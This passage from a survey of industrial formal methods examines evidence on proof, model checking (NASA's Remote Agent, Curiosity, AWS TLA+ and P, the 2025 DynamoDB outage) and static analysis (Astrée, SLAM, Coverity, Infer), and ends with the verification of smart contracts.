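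The comparison Jones asked for would require a company to build the same controller twice, once with proof and once with tests, and it has little reason to pay for that. Even the success of DO-178B is hard to explain. Rushby (2011) examined the evidence that it works and discussed several possible reasons in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. One possible reason is caution. According to slides from NASA's Langley Research Center, avionics code is very conservative and receives far more testing than almost any other software.

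The published cases may also leave out some successes. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, a paper on experiments at Rockwell Collins, argues that people often don't recognise successful tools as formal methods because they associate the term with early prototypes. This bias counters the tendency to publish only successes, and nobody knows which is larger.

The best-supported benefit of proof in aviation is economic. Airbus and Dassault report that it lets them reach the assurance authorities require with less repeated work, but this does not show that their aircraft are safer than their competitors'.

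### The Boeing 737 MAX

Moy and Ledinot observe that errors in software already in service tend to lie in the requirements rather than the code. The Boeing 737 MAX is the most serious recent example. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

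MCAS used one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Each time MCAS acted, it could move the horizontal stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they released them.

The October 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed reliance on a single sensor among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. Boeing had considered this reliance acceptable because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, which real crews had to deal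 with at the same time.

Neither body attributed the crashes to MCAS code that violated its requirements. If the requirement was to push the nose down whenever the sensor showed a high angle, code that did so met the requirement even when the sensor was broken, and a unit proof would have succeeded.

A proof about the whole aircraft might have done better. An engineer could have modelled the sensor, MCAS and the stabiliser, and tried to prove that no single sensor fault could push the nose down repeatedly. The attempt would have failed and revealed the dangerous sequence of events. However, Boeing already knew that a sensor could fail and was relying on the pilots to respond. Its engineers might well have assumed a prompt crew response in the model, and the proof could then have succeeded. Writing that assumption down would at least have given the certification authority something specific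 to question.

The Indonesian investigators also found one mismatch between the software and its requirements. A warning that the two angle sensors disagreed was meant to work on every 737 MAX, but the display software enabled it only for airlines that had bought an optional indicator. The Lion Air aircraft lacked the warning, which could have helped the crew and the mechanics identify the faulty sensor. Either a simple test or an attempt to prove that the display software met its requirements would have exposed the error. Boeing had discovered it in 2017, before either crash, and decided to postpone the fix until a later software update.

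## Model checking of spacecraft software and cloud services

Airbus's unit proofs deal with one function at a time. When several tasks run at once, the system can fail even if every function is correct, because the tasks' steps happen in an unlucky order. Engineers at NASA and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, have used model checking to look for such errors. They mostly checked models of their designs instead of proving all the code correct.

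### A deadlock between two tasks

Suppose task B sends work to task A and then waits for a reply. When A has nothing to do, it sleeps. B's signal wakes A if A is asleep but has no effect if A is awake, so B also adds one to a counter each time it signals. Before going to sleep, A checks whether the counter has changed. B can signal before the check, between the check and A falling asleep, or after A is asleep.

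| Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|
| B signals, A checks | A sees that the counter has changed and does the work |
| A checks, A sleeps, B signals | The signal wakes A, which does the work |
| A checks, B signals, A sleeps | A misses the signal and sleeps, while B waits for a reply |

The last case is a deadlock, because each task is waiting for the other. Testers might run the program thousands of times without seeing it, since the gap between A's check and its sleep may last only a few processor instructions.

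A model checker starts from the initial state and tries every step that either task could take next. It records each new state, continues from there, and turns back when it reaches a state it has already seen. If it finds a state in which neither task can move, it prints the steps that led there: A checks, B signals, A sleeps. The trace suggests putting the check and the sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that the other task cannot interrupt.

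Recording states saves a lot of work. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, but each task has only 11 possible positions, so there are at most 121 combinations of positions. Variables multiply the number of states, and a counter that can grow without limit makes it infinite. Engineers therefore have to simplify a program before they can check it exhaustively.

### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

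A deadlock like this one interrupted an experiment on Deep Space 1, a probe that NASA launched in October 1998. The experiment tested the Remote Agent, a program that planned and carried out the spacecraft's activities by itself. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, call the mission the first operational use of artificial intelligence in space flight. They had used SPIN, a model checker from Bell Labs, to analyse part of the Remote Agent in 1997, while it was in development.

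The team studied the Executive, the component that carries out plans by running several tasks at once. One task may need a camera on while another needs it off, so each task must first lock the condition it needs in a shared table. A monitoring program runs whenever the table or the state of the spacecraft changes, and checks that every locked condition still holds. The team reduced about 3,000 lines of LISP to a 500-line model of the operations on this table, with only a few tasks and conditions. They then checked whether every task releases all its locks before it ends, and whether every task that depends on a locked condition stops if that condition fails.

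The analysis exposed five errors. One violated the first requirement, three violated the second, and one merely made some code run twice. One of the serious errors was that the monitoring program could miss a change that came after it checked for changes but before it went to sleep. The Remote Agent's programmers said they probably wouldn't have found the errors any other way.

The work took about 13 person-weeks, 12 of them spent building the model. Each SPIN check took at most 20 seconds and explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states. The team simplified the program informally, so other errors may have been missing from the model, but every error they found in the model was also in the LISP code.

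The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May 1999. The next morning it failed to carry out a command because two of its tasks were each waiting for an event that only the other could supply. The cause was a missing critical section between a check and a wait, the same pattern that SPIN had found two years earlier. Programmers had written this part of the code after the 1997 analysis ended, so nobody had model-checked it. More than 300 hours of system-level tests had not triggered the error either. The spacecraft was otherwise healthy, and the team completed the experiment's remaining objectives on 21 May. They prepared a patch but did not send it, because they had not tested it enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again.

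This is unusually direct evidence for model checking, because it had found a kind of error that testing had missed, and an error of that kind later caused a failure in space. The failure also suggests an easier precaution. The 1997 team had already proposed the right fix, so the programmers could have searched all later code for a check followed by an unprotected wait.

After the failure, Havelund's group tried to find the error without being told where it was. Some members read the code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines. The others wrote a model of them in Java, which a new tool translated for SPIN, and found the deadlock within two days. This is weaker evidence than the 1997 result because the group knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the Executive, and members of both teams recognised the earlier pattern.

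The Java model also shows how a simplification can distort a program. The real counter could grow without limit, so the model used one that went 0, 1, 2 and back to 0. Three signals in a row would leave this counter unchanged, so the checker could report a deadlock that the real program would avoid. The group later built a tool that replaced the counters with true-or-false facts, such as "the two counters are equal". Increasing one of two equal counters makes them unequal, but increasing one of two unequal counters may or may not make them equal, so the checker tries both outcomes. The simplified program can therefore do everything the real one can, and perhaps more.

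### The Curiosity rover

Building a model by hand took most of the effort in checking the Remote Agent. For the Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in August 2012, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool that extracts models for SPIN from C code. The rover's software runs 120 tasks in parallel, and badly coordinated tasks had been a significant cause of trouble on earlier missions. The engineers checked several critical components, including the file system, the data-management software, and the algorithm that decides which of two computers takes control when the spacecraft starts. They found and removed several vulnerabilities before launch. NASA's rules prevent them from publishing the flight code, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the vulnerabilities were.

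The engineers demonstrated the method on public code instead, using a published algorithm for a queue that several tasks can use from both ends. Its designers had supplied a summary of a proof. An attempt to reconstruct the proof with a theorem prover, made as a master's project, showed that both the proof and the algorithm were wrong. That attempt took several months, and so did proving the corrected version. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport later showed that a model checker could expose the flaw in less than two days, most of them spent writing the model. With the model extracted automatically, the whole run took about 12 seconds, including 0.02 seconds for SPIN's search.

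These times overstate the advantage of model checking, because the later researchers knew the algorithm was faulty. The 12-second run also covered only a small program in which one task added numbers to the queue and another removed them. That was enough to find an error, but a run that found no errors would not have proved the queue correct for every program that might use it. The theorem prover did prove this for the corrected version.

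SPIN was only one of many precautions. The team also ran four static analysers every night. In 145 code reviews, the programmers dealt with about 40,000 comments and tool reports, 84% of which led to changes.

### TLA+ at Amazon

AWS engineers began using formal specification and model checking in 2011. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes their experience with TLA+, a language designed by Lamport. Engineers use it to describe what a system must do and how the design does it, including every event that might disturb the system, such as a crash, a lost message or an operator's action. A model checker called TLC then looks for a sequence of events that breaks a requirement.

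By 2015, Amazon engineers had applied TLA+ to ten large systems. Some of the more complex ones were the file storage service S3, the database DynamoDB, and EBS, which provides virtual disks. The engineers wrote some of the models in PlusCal, which is closer to ordinary code and can be translated automatically into TLA+.

| System | Part modelled | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Fault-tolerant network algorithm | 804 | Two bugs, then others in proposed optimisations |
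| S3 | Redistribution of stored data | 645 | One bug, then another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB | Replication and group membership | 939 | Three bugs |
| EBS | Volume management | 102 | Three bugs |
| Lock manager | Data structure shared without locks | 223 | No bugs found, one missed |
| Lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 | One bug, and an optimisation checked |

DynamoDB keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Its designer, Tim Rath, first ran long stress tests and simulated lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He also wrote informal proofs, which exposed several bugs in early versions. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a model in a couple of weeks. TLC, running on ten machines, found that a particular sequence of failures and recoveries could lose data. The shortest sequence that exposed the bug had 35 steps.

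Such a sequence is very unlikely on any one occasion, but cloud services handle so many requests that it can still occur. In 2013, S3 was regularly handling 1.1 million requests a second. At that rate, an event with a one-in-a-trillion chance on each request would happen about every ten and a half days.

Rath is convinced that more testing and review would not have found the bug. Nobody can verify this, but thorough testing did come before the formal work here, unlike with seL4. Another engineer, Bogdan Munteanu, modelled an algorithm with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. TLC found the bug in seconds. His team had already designed and reviewed a fix, but TLC showed that the same problem could still arise through a different sequence of steps.

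The engineers missed the bug in the lock manager's data structure because it concerned liveness and they had checked only safety. A safety requirement forbids something, such as losing data, while a liveness requirement says that something must eventually happen, such as a reply to every request. TLC also checks a system of limited size, so it can miss a bug that needs more servers or requests than the model includes. The article gives "we do not know" as the answer to engineers who asked how they could know that the running code matched the checked design.

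All six authors did this work as Amazon engineers, and Newcombe had been trying to persuade his colleagues to adopt such methods. The article states that seven teams had used TLA+ and all had found it valuable, and that engineers at every level had got useful results within two to three weeks. A decade later, Brooker and Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that as use spread beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to learn TLA+ and become productive with it. The earlier figure of two to three weeks probably reflects the first users' enthusiasm. Brooker was one of those users. He taught himself TLA+ and used PlusCal to find three bugs.

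### From models to faster code

AWS responded to these difficulties with P, a language in which engineers describe a system as a set of state machines that send one another messages. This resembles the way Amazon's programmers already design services. P's best-known use was in a change to S3. Previously, a customer who replaced a file and immediately read it back might receive the old version. In 2020, AWS began guaranteeing that a read would return the latest version. The engineers modelled the new protocol in P and removed several design errors before writing the final system.

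In 2023 the P team added PObserve, a tool that takes the logs of a running system and checks whether the P model allows the recorded behaviour. This partly answers the question that Newcombe and colleagues couldn't, but it covers only behaviour that has occurred.

According to Brooker and Desai, formal methods have also let normally cautious engineers make systems faster. By modelling how the Aurora database commits transactions, engineers found that a commit could take one and a half network round trips instead of two. On Amazon's Graviton 2 processor, optimised RSA encryption code handled up to 94% more operations, and engineers proved the code correct using HOL Light, the proof assistant that Harrison used at Intel. These gains are easier to measure than prevented bugs, but it is harder to know which of the optimisations a company would have released after ordinary testing alone.

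### Reasoning about access policies

AWS customers write policies that say who may do what with their data. A policy might let a user named Eve read any file whose name matches "photo-\*.jpg", where the asterisk stands for any text. Suppose an administrator shortens this to "photo-\*" and wants to know whether the change gives Eve any new access. An SMT solver can search for a request that the new policy allows and the old one denies, such as a request to read "photo-1.png". If none exists, the new policy is no more permissive than the old one.

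AWS's tool Zelkova turns questions about policies into formulas of this kind. Within five years its use grew from about a thousand solver calls a day to a billion. Policies suit automatic proof because they are short and have no loops. The developers could also offer customers ready-made checks instead of asking them to write specifications. The answers are correct only if AWS's authorisation engine, the program that allows or denies each request, interprets policies the same way Zelkova does.

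### The authorisation engine

In 2019 AWS decided it needed more assurance before changing its authorization engine, a Java program that controlled access to more than 200 services. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how they replaced it over four years. The engine handles a billion requests a second, a figure AWS has since raised to more than 1.2 billion. The existing program used features of Java that verification tools handled poorly, so the team wrote a new engine in Dafny, designed for proof as seL4 was, and translated it into Java.

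The core of the specification is short. It allows a request if at least one matching rule allows it and no matching rule denies it. Otherwise, it denies the request. Defining exactly when a rule matches was the hard part, because customers depended on the old engine's behaviour, including undocumented details. The team proved 52 statements about the specification, including that a denial always overrides a permission, and also tested it against the old engine on real and generated data.

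The new engine has 2,751 lines of program code in Dafny and 11,570 lines of specification and proof. Another 1,557 lines describe how Java's standard libraries behave, and Dafny assumes these descriptions are correct. The proofs do not cover the translation to Java. The team wrote its own translator to produce readable Java, which the old engine's maintainers could review without knowing Dafny.

Throughout 2023, the new engine ran alongside the old one on customers' requests, without affecting the answers they received. The team gradually increased the share of requests from 0.1% to 100%. The comparison exposed cases where the specification did not match the old engine, which the proofs could not detect. The team deployed eight versions this way, and the last agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, or about 12 days of traffic at a billion requests a second. Testing and validation took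 about a third of the effort, as much as the specification, proofs and programming together.

The engine entered service in early 2024 without incident and, according to Chakarov and colleagues, made decisions three times as fast as the old one. An AWS talk from the same year gives a 65% improvement in performance. The two figures agree if the 65% is a reduction in time, since a task that takes 35% as long runs almost three times as fast. Some of the gain may come simply from rewriting a program that was about a decade old and measuring the new version's speed on real traffic. AWS has used verification in other security-critical software, including the policy language Cedar. The figures for scale, speed and bugs come almost entirely from the company's own engineers.

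### The outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB became unreachable in AWS's Northern Virginia region, and many other services failed with it. The fault lay in the system that manages DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's directory for turning names into numerical addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program, the Planner, regularly writes plans for distributing traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, install the plans independently, so that updates can continue if one copy fails. With invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

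1. One Enactor takes plan 110, confirms that it is newer than the plan in use, and is then delayed.
2. A second Enactor installs plan 145 and starts deleting plans that are much older.
3. The first Enactor installs plan 110 without repeating its check.
4. The second Enactor deletes plan 110 because it is so old, and DynamoDB's name no longer leads to any address.

The Deep Space 1 deadlock had the same underlying cause. In both cases, a program checked something, another program changed it, and the first program acted on the outdated result.

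AWS engineers had specified DynamoDB's core replication protocol in TLA+ and rechecked it when new features affected it, according to a 2022 Amazon paper quoted in *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, a discussion on a TLA+ mailing list. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team acknowledged that the DNS system had no formal model in a talk at AWS's annual conference, transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

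After the outage, Howard's team used Amazon's AI assistant, Q, to help write a TLA+ model of the DNS system. They found that the original design was correct but the code had gradually departed from it. Howard admitted that a model written at the start would therefore not necessarily have prevented the outage. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), an outside engineer's account of the talk, draws the same conclusion. Updating and rechecking the model after each change might have exposed the error, but only if engineers had recognised that these small changes mattered.

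The team also used Amazon Q to compare the model with the code that had been running that day. It found the differences that had led to the failure, but also some that were deliberate simplifications in the model, so engineers still had to judge which ones mattered. They repeated the comparison after correcting the code, and had the corrected version running in every region by 28 October.

Outsiders wrote models too. Younas (2025) used SPIN to show how such an error could arise, and Murat Demirbas adapted that model in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025). Younas acknowledges the benefit of hindsight, which makes it much easier to know which few steps to include in a model.

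A model of the DNS system would also have covered only the beginning of the outage. The first bad update was hard to undo because of a second fault. Each update had to save a pointer to the plan in use for rollback, and updates failed when that plan no longer existed. Engineers had to repair the entries by hand, and DynamoDB was reachable again by 2:40 a.m. But the disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., mainly because EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, was slow to recover.

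While DynamoDB was down, the software that manages EC2's physical servers lost its temporary claims on many of them. When the database came back, the software tried to renew so many claims at once that they expired before it could finish. It then queued more attempts, which added to the load. Engineers stopped this by limiting new work and restarting some of the computers that ran the software.

Newcombe and colleagues had written ten years earlier that they did not know how to predict this kind of failure with a model. The software may follow its design at every step and never truly deadlock, yet customers cannot use it. A strict limit on response times would not solve the problem, because AWS's disks, networks and operating systems do not guarantee response times. Brooker and Desai report that AWS increasingly uses simulation to estimate how a system behaves under load, sometimes starting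 from existing TLA+ and P models. They say the tools are still at an early stage and the modelling is expensive and complex.

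## Static analysis of large code bases

Static analysers work on the code itself, so engineers can rerun them after every change, and some can cover millions of lines. A model of a design, by contrast, cannot show that the code has departed from it, as AWS's code had.

### Ranges in a five-line loop

Most sound analysers rest on abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s. Instead of running a program on single values, the analyser works through it with descriptions that each cover many values. The simplest description is a range. In this loop, *i* is a whole number:

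```
1  i = 0
2  while i < 100:
3      x = 1000 / (i + 1)
4      i = i + 1
5  y = 1000 / (200 - i)
```

Line 3 would fail if *i* were −1, and line 5 would fail if *i* were 200. The analyser starts with the range 0 to 0 at line 2. After one pass through the loop, *i* may also be 1, so the range becomes 0 to 1, and after another it becomes 0 to 2. Continuing would take 100 passes, and for some loops it would never end. The analyser therefore uses a shortcut called widening. Because the upper limit keeps growing, the analyser drops it and tries "0 or more".

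The analyser then checks whether this guess still holds after another pass through the loop. The test on line 2 lets only values from 0 to 99 into the loop, and line 4 turns these into 1 to 100. These values and the initial 0 are all 0 or more, so the guess is an invariant. The analyser finds this invariant itself, whereas a person had to supply the one in the binary search proof.

Line 3 divides by a number from 1 to 100, so it cannot divide by zero. But after the loop, the analyser has established only that *i* is at least 100. That range includes 200, which would make line 5 divide by zero, so the analyser warns about line 5. Widening caused this false alarm, and a further step called narrowing removes it. Since only 0 and the values from 1 to 100 can reach line 2, the analyser shrinks the range to 0 to 100. Then *i* must be exactly 100 when the loop ends, so line 5 divides by 100.

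Other false alarms remain because ranges cannot express relations between variables. Suppose a program sets *B* to true when *x* is 0, and later divides by *x* only if *B* is false. An analyser that tracks *x* and *B* separately cannot rule out that *x* is 0 while *B* is false, so it warns of a division by zero. To avoid the false alarm, it must record which values of *x* go with each value of *B*. Control programs have thousands of such true-or-false variables, and recording every combination would take far too much time and memory, so the designers must choose which relations to track.

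### Astrée and Airbus flight control

The Cousots and their colleagues at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began building the analyser Astrée in November 2001. It checks for operations that the C standard leaves undefined, such as division by zero and access outside an array, and for arithmetic overflow and violations of user-added assertions. It doesn't check that a program does what it is meant to do, so the control-surface function with 22 typed in place of 20 would pass.

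In November 2003, Astrée proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 contained no run-time errors, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. It analysed the program's 132,000 lines of C in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC and raised no false alarms. Airbus began using Astrée on the A380's flight control software at the end of 2004, a few months before that aircraft first flew. The A380 program has a million lines, according to Cousot (2007).

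General-purpose analysers would have raised too many false alarms to be much use for proving large programs free of errors. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2007) estimate that with a false alarm rate of 5% on a few hundred thousand lines, engineers would need several person-years to show by hand that no error was possible. The team therefore specialised Astrée for one family of programs, which read their sensors, compute outputs, wait for the next clock tick and repeat. These programs never request memory while running, and no function in them calls itself.

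The team started with a program from this family that had run for ten years without a runtime error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. They traced a few alarms to their cause, improved the analyser and ran it again. One improvement typically removed dozens of alarms, sometimes hundreds, because a range that is too wide at one point causes warnings throughout the code that depends on it.

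Digital filters, which smooth sensor readings, show what specialising involved. One of the École's examples computes each output from recent inputs plus 1.5 times the last output minus 0.7 times the one before. The last two terms partly cancel, and the output stays bounded. But if the analyser has established only that both earlier outputs lie between −*M* and *M*, it must allow for these terms adding up to as much as 2.2*M*. Its computed range then more than doubles at every step until it warns of overflow. Astrée can describe two successive outputs together, with an ellipse that contains every pair the filter can produce, and it finds that this filter's output stays between −1,327.05 and 1,327.05.

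The École describes Astrée as fully automatic, but its users at Airbus had to work to remove false alarms. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris report on a control program of about 200,000 lines that took six hours to analyse. The first run produced 467 alarms. The engineers traced some to a small routine that the program used in many places. In one case, the analyser gave the routine's output a range 200 times as wide as that of its input. No setting could correct this, so Astrée's developers added an option to widen less often, which cut the total to 327. The engineers then turned to the next cause, a function that interpolates between table entries.

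Users of Astrée could not ignore alarms that looked harmless, because the proof holds only if somebody deals with every alarm. Suppose a program writes to an array of four elements at a position that may be anything from 0 to 10. Astrée warns about this line and then assumes that the program stops if the position is above 3. The real program might carry on, overwrite a neighbouring variable with zero, and later divide by it. Astrée gives no warning about that division because it assumes the program has already stopped.

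Specialisation also limits where the result applies. A successor, AstréeA, handles programs that run several tasks at once. Airbus supplied an example of 1.6 million lines. ANR's *INS*, a document from the French agency that funded the project, reports that after four years of work AstréeA could analyse all of it, but with many alarms.

Most published uses of sound analysers are still in embedded control software like that of Airbus and Dassault. The École also mentions the manoeuvring of spacecraft. AbsInt, which also sells CompCert, has sold Astrée since 2009.

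### Static Driver Verifier

Microsoft also chose one family of programs, the drivers that connect devices to Windows, but it checked them against rules specific to Windows. For example, a driver must strictly alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (Ball, Levin and Rajamani, 2011) explains how Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier checks such rules.

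Suppose a driver acquires a lock if *x* > 0, does some work, and releases the lock if *x* > 0. The tool first builds a simplified program that tracks the lock but ignores *x*, so each condition can be true or false. A model checker finds a path that skips the acquire but performs the release, which releases a lock the driver doesn't hold. A solver then checks this path against the real code and finds that *x* would have to be both positive and not positive. The tool changes the simplified program to track whether *x* > 0 and tries again. This time the model checker finds no violation, so the driver obeys the locking rule.

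The simplified program can do everything the driver can, so a pass is meant to prove that the driver follows the rule. But the proof depends on hand-written models of the Windows functions that the driver calls. The tool may also never finish, because it can keep adding facts forever. In one run of 100 drivers against 80 rules, Microsoft stopped any check that took longer than 20 minutes, and over 97% of the checks gave a definite answer. The largest of these drivers had about 30,000 lines, and the tool cannot handle programs ten times that size. It also assumes that only one task runs at a time.

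While developing Windows 7, Microsoft required its own drivers and the sample drivers it gives to other companies to pass the verifier. The verifier found 270 real bugs in 140 of them, even though every other checking tool had been applied first. Microsoft fixed all the bugs found in its own drivers. Of the defects reported, 90% were real in drivers written to an older Windows interface and 98% were real in drivers written to a newer one. Microsoft Research lists a 2010 paper whose title gives a false alarm rate under 4%, so the rate must depend on what the team counted.

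The newer interface did better partly because its designers wrote the rules while designing it. When they couldn't express a rule naturally, they tried to change the interface. Microsoft could ask its own staff to work this way, but most drivers come from hardware companies, and Ball and his colleagues have no reliable data on bugs found at those companies.

### Coverity and Infer

Coverity, a company founded on university research, deliberately gave up soundness. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) describes how its analyser skips constructs that cause many false alarms, and whole functions or files if necessary. By December 2009, about 700 customers had licensed the analyser for more than a billion lines of code in total.

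Coverity found that customers start to ignore a tool once more than about 30% of its reports are false. Real bugs then get lost among the false ones, and programmers begin to dismiss any report they find hard to understand. Coverity aimed for a false-report rate under 20% in its established checks, and usually put reducing false alarms ahead of finding more bugs. For years it didn't look for errors in the timing of parallel tasks because they were hard to explain to customers, though not too difficult to find.

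Many customers ran the analyser as part of a nightly build. Those with more than about a thousand reported bugs tended to fix only new ones. One company had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors when it installed a better version of the tool, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious because his team's progress seemed to have vanished. Bessey and colleagues give no total for bugs fixed.

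Facebook, now Meta, has published such totals for Infer. REF (2021), a case study from Britain's assessment of university research, traces the tool to work at two London universities and a start-up that Facebook bought in 2013. Infer summarises what each function needs and what it may return, then uses that summary wherever other code calls the function, so after a change it has to reanalyse only the affected functions. The summaries also let it find errors that span several functions. In the cryptographic library OpenSSL, it found a missing value that came from a function several calls away from the line that would have crashed.

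Facebook's team first ran its static analyzer, Infer, every night on the whole Android app. The team checked the results by hand, believed that fewer than 20% were false alarms, and assigned 20 to 30 reports to the developers best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none. The team then had Infer post comments on each change during code review, usually within 15 to 20 minutes. Developers then fixed over 70% of the reports, although the analysis and the rate of false alarms were the same. When Facebook released Infer's source code in 2015, it said developers had recently been fixing around 80% of the reports.

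The comparison wasn't controlled. The nightly reports were few and concerned old code that had already survived some use, while the later ones concerned code its author had just written. But Facebook's developers cited these differences to explain their responses. During a review they were already thinking about the code, whereas a nightly report interrupted other work and might concern code a former employee had written. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, but a report's timing can matter as much as its accuracy.

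By 2019, developers had fixed more than 100,000 issues that Infer reported. Zoncolan, a Facebook tool that follows untrusted data through 100 million lines of server code, found 43.3% of the severe security bugs the company detected in a six-month period. Only about a third of its checks ran during code review, but developers fixed 211 severe bugs found by those checks, compared with 122 found by scans of the whole program.

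### Bugs fixed and bugs left

Supporters of sound analysis argue that a list of warnings gives no assurance until every warning is explained. Cousot (2007) argues that the only effective solution is zero false alarms, which amounts to full verification. Coverity's founders instead judged a tool by the serious bugs it found, and they believed customers mostly didn't notice the errors it missed.

Suppose a program has 100 bugs. A sound analyser reports all of them among 1,000 warnings, and an unsound one reports 40 of them among 50 warnings. If developers fix 70% of the bugs that the unsound tool reports, they remove 28. To remove as many with the sound analyser, they would have to examine about 280 warnings, most of them false. If they stop sooner, the unsound tool removes more bugs. *AstréeA* argues that Astrée disproved the claim that sound analysers raise too many false alarms to be useful.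 Astrée did so for Airbus's control programs, but social network apps change thousands of times a day, and nobody has specialised an analyser for them to the same degree.

An unsound tool is of little use on a program that may have no bugs at all, because finding nothing leaves the engineers about as uncertain as before. Mauborgne explains in the slides *ASTRÉE* that Airbus expected bug finders to be useless because its critical software has very few errors, if any, and each one is very costly. The two sides are therefore mostly describing different kinds of software, and each seems right about its own.

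Facebook's and Microsoft's records show that imperfect tools get many bugs fixed, but Facebook counts as a fix any change that makes a report disappear, even if the error could never have occurred. The totals also depend on how many bugs the code had to begin with, a point Donaldson makes about fuzzing. Microsoft's 270 bugs are more informative than a larger number from unchecked code would be, because the other tools had already missed them.

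No deployment record shows how many bugs remain. Facebook knew of about 11 vulnerabilities that Zoncolan should have caught but didn't, and it could count only those found in other ways. A bug in an early version of Coverity's analyser made it ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months. Some of Coverity's prospective customers planted errors in their code to see if the tool would find them. This measures what a tool misses, though planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

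If a sound analyser raises no alarms, the program has no remaining errors of the class it covers, provided that the information people supplied is correct. Delmas and Souyris had to supply a range for every sensor input and a limit of 3.6 million clock ticks on how long the program would run. They also rewrote some assembly functions in C and removed others. If a sensor on a real aircraft goes outside its stated range, the proof no longer applies.

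## Smart contracts under attack

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold money in the form of digital tokens, and it pays out to anyone whose request satisfies its code. An aircraft sensor leaves its stated range only by accident, but attackers deliberately look for inputs that a contract's programmers didn't expect. Anyone can study the code, rehearse an attack on a private copy, and try to keep whatever they take. The owners often can't correct a running contract quickly. Many contracts are short enough to prove correct in detail, which makes them a test of whether people specified the right things.

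### A pool that rounds the wrong way

Many contracts are pools that exchange one token for another. Suppose a pool holds *x* units of token A and *y* units of token B, and sets its prices so that *x* × *y* stays the same. A trader who takes *d* units of B must then pay this many units of A:

payment = *x* × *d* / (*y* − *d*)

The contract calculates in whole units, so the programmer has to choose which way to round. Suppose the programmer rounds the payment down.

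In a pool with a million units of each token, 100 units of B should cost 100.01 units of A, but because of rounding the trader pays 100. The pool always loses less than one unit per trade this way, which is normally worth far less than the fee for running the trade.

In a pool with ten units of each token, four units of B should cost 6.67 units of A, but the trader pays only 6. The pool now holds 16 units of A and 6 of B. The trader then takes 7 units of A, which should cost 4.67 units of B, but pays only 4. The trader ends up with the same amount of B as before and one more unit of A, a tenth of the pool's original A.

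The invariant that no trade may reduce *x* × *y* forbids this. The first trade breaks it, because the product falls from 100 to 96. If the programmer rounds up instead, the payment *p* is at least *x* × *d* / (*y* − *d*), so the new product, (*x* + *p*)(*y* − *d*), is at least *x*(*y* − *d*) + *x* × *d*, which equals *x* × *y*. This proof covers pools of every size, so nobody has to guess that small pools are the dangerous ones. OtterSec's *Move*, an introduction for auditors, notes that programmers can also have the contract check such an invariant after each trade and cancel any trade that breaks it.

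### Defects found before any loss

In 2020 the blockchain Ethereum was preparing a new system for agreeing on its ledger. Anyone who wanted to help run it had to lock up ether, Ethereum's currency, in a single deposit contract. *End-to-End Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Smart Contract*, by Park, Zhang and Rosu, describes how their company, Runtime Verification, verified that contract for the Ethereum Foundation.

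The contract summarizes its deposits in a tree of hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Each deposit is hashed, then each pair of hashes, and so on until one hash, the root, is left. The tree has room for 2³² deposits, about 4.3 billion, and rebuilding it after each deposit would be far too slow, so the contract calculates only the hashes between the newest deposit and the root. The main theorem is that this shortcut gives the same root as rebuilding the whole tree.

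The team thought the code was correct until they failed to prove the theorem. To calculate the root, the contract reads the number of deposits in binary, one digit for each level of the tree. A tree with two levels has room for four deposits. Four is 100 in binary, but the contract reads only the last two digits, 00, and returns the root of an empty tree. The real contract would have made the same mistake after 2³² deposits. Nobody could have triggered it, since each deposit requires at least one ether and fewer than 130 million ether existed. The developers still fixed it by changing the contract so that it never fills the last place in the tree.

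The team also verified the compiled program to avoid having to trust the compiler, and this exposed several compiler bugs. One weakness in the compiled code let the contract accept a malformed request of 196 bytes instead of the proper 356, and the sender would have lost the deposit. Another bug set a fixed fee for an internal operation, so the contract could have stopped accepting deposits if Ethereum had raised its fees. The verifiers found this bug late because their specification had considered only the current fees. They realised that a requirement was missing when they reviewed the specification with the contract's developers.

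The developers fixed all these defects. They later rewrote the contract in another language, and the repository *deposit-contract-verification* (2020) contains the proofs for the new version. The first verification took seven person-weeks, and the team did some of the proof by hand, without checking it by machine. The contract is a poor test of resistance to theft because it never pays out the money it takes in.

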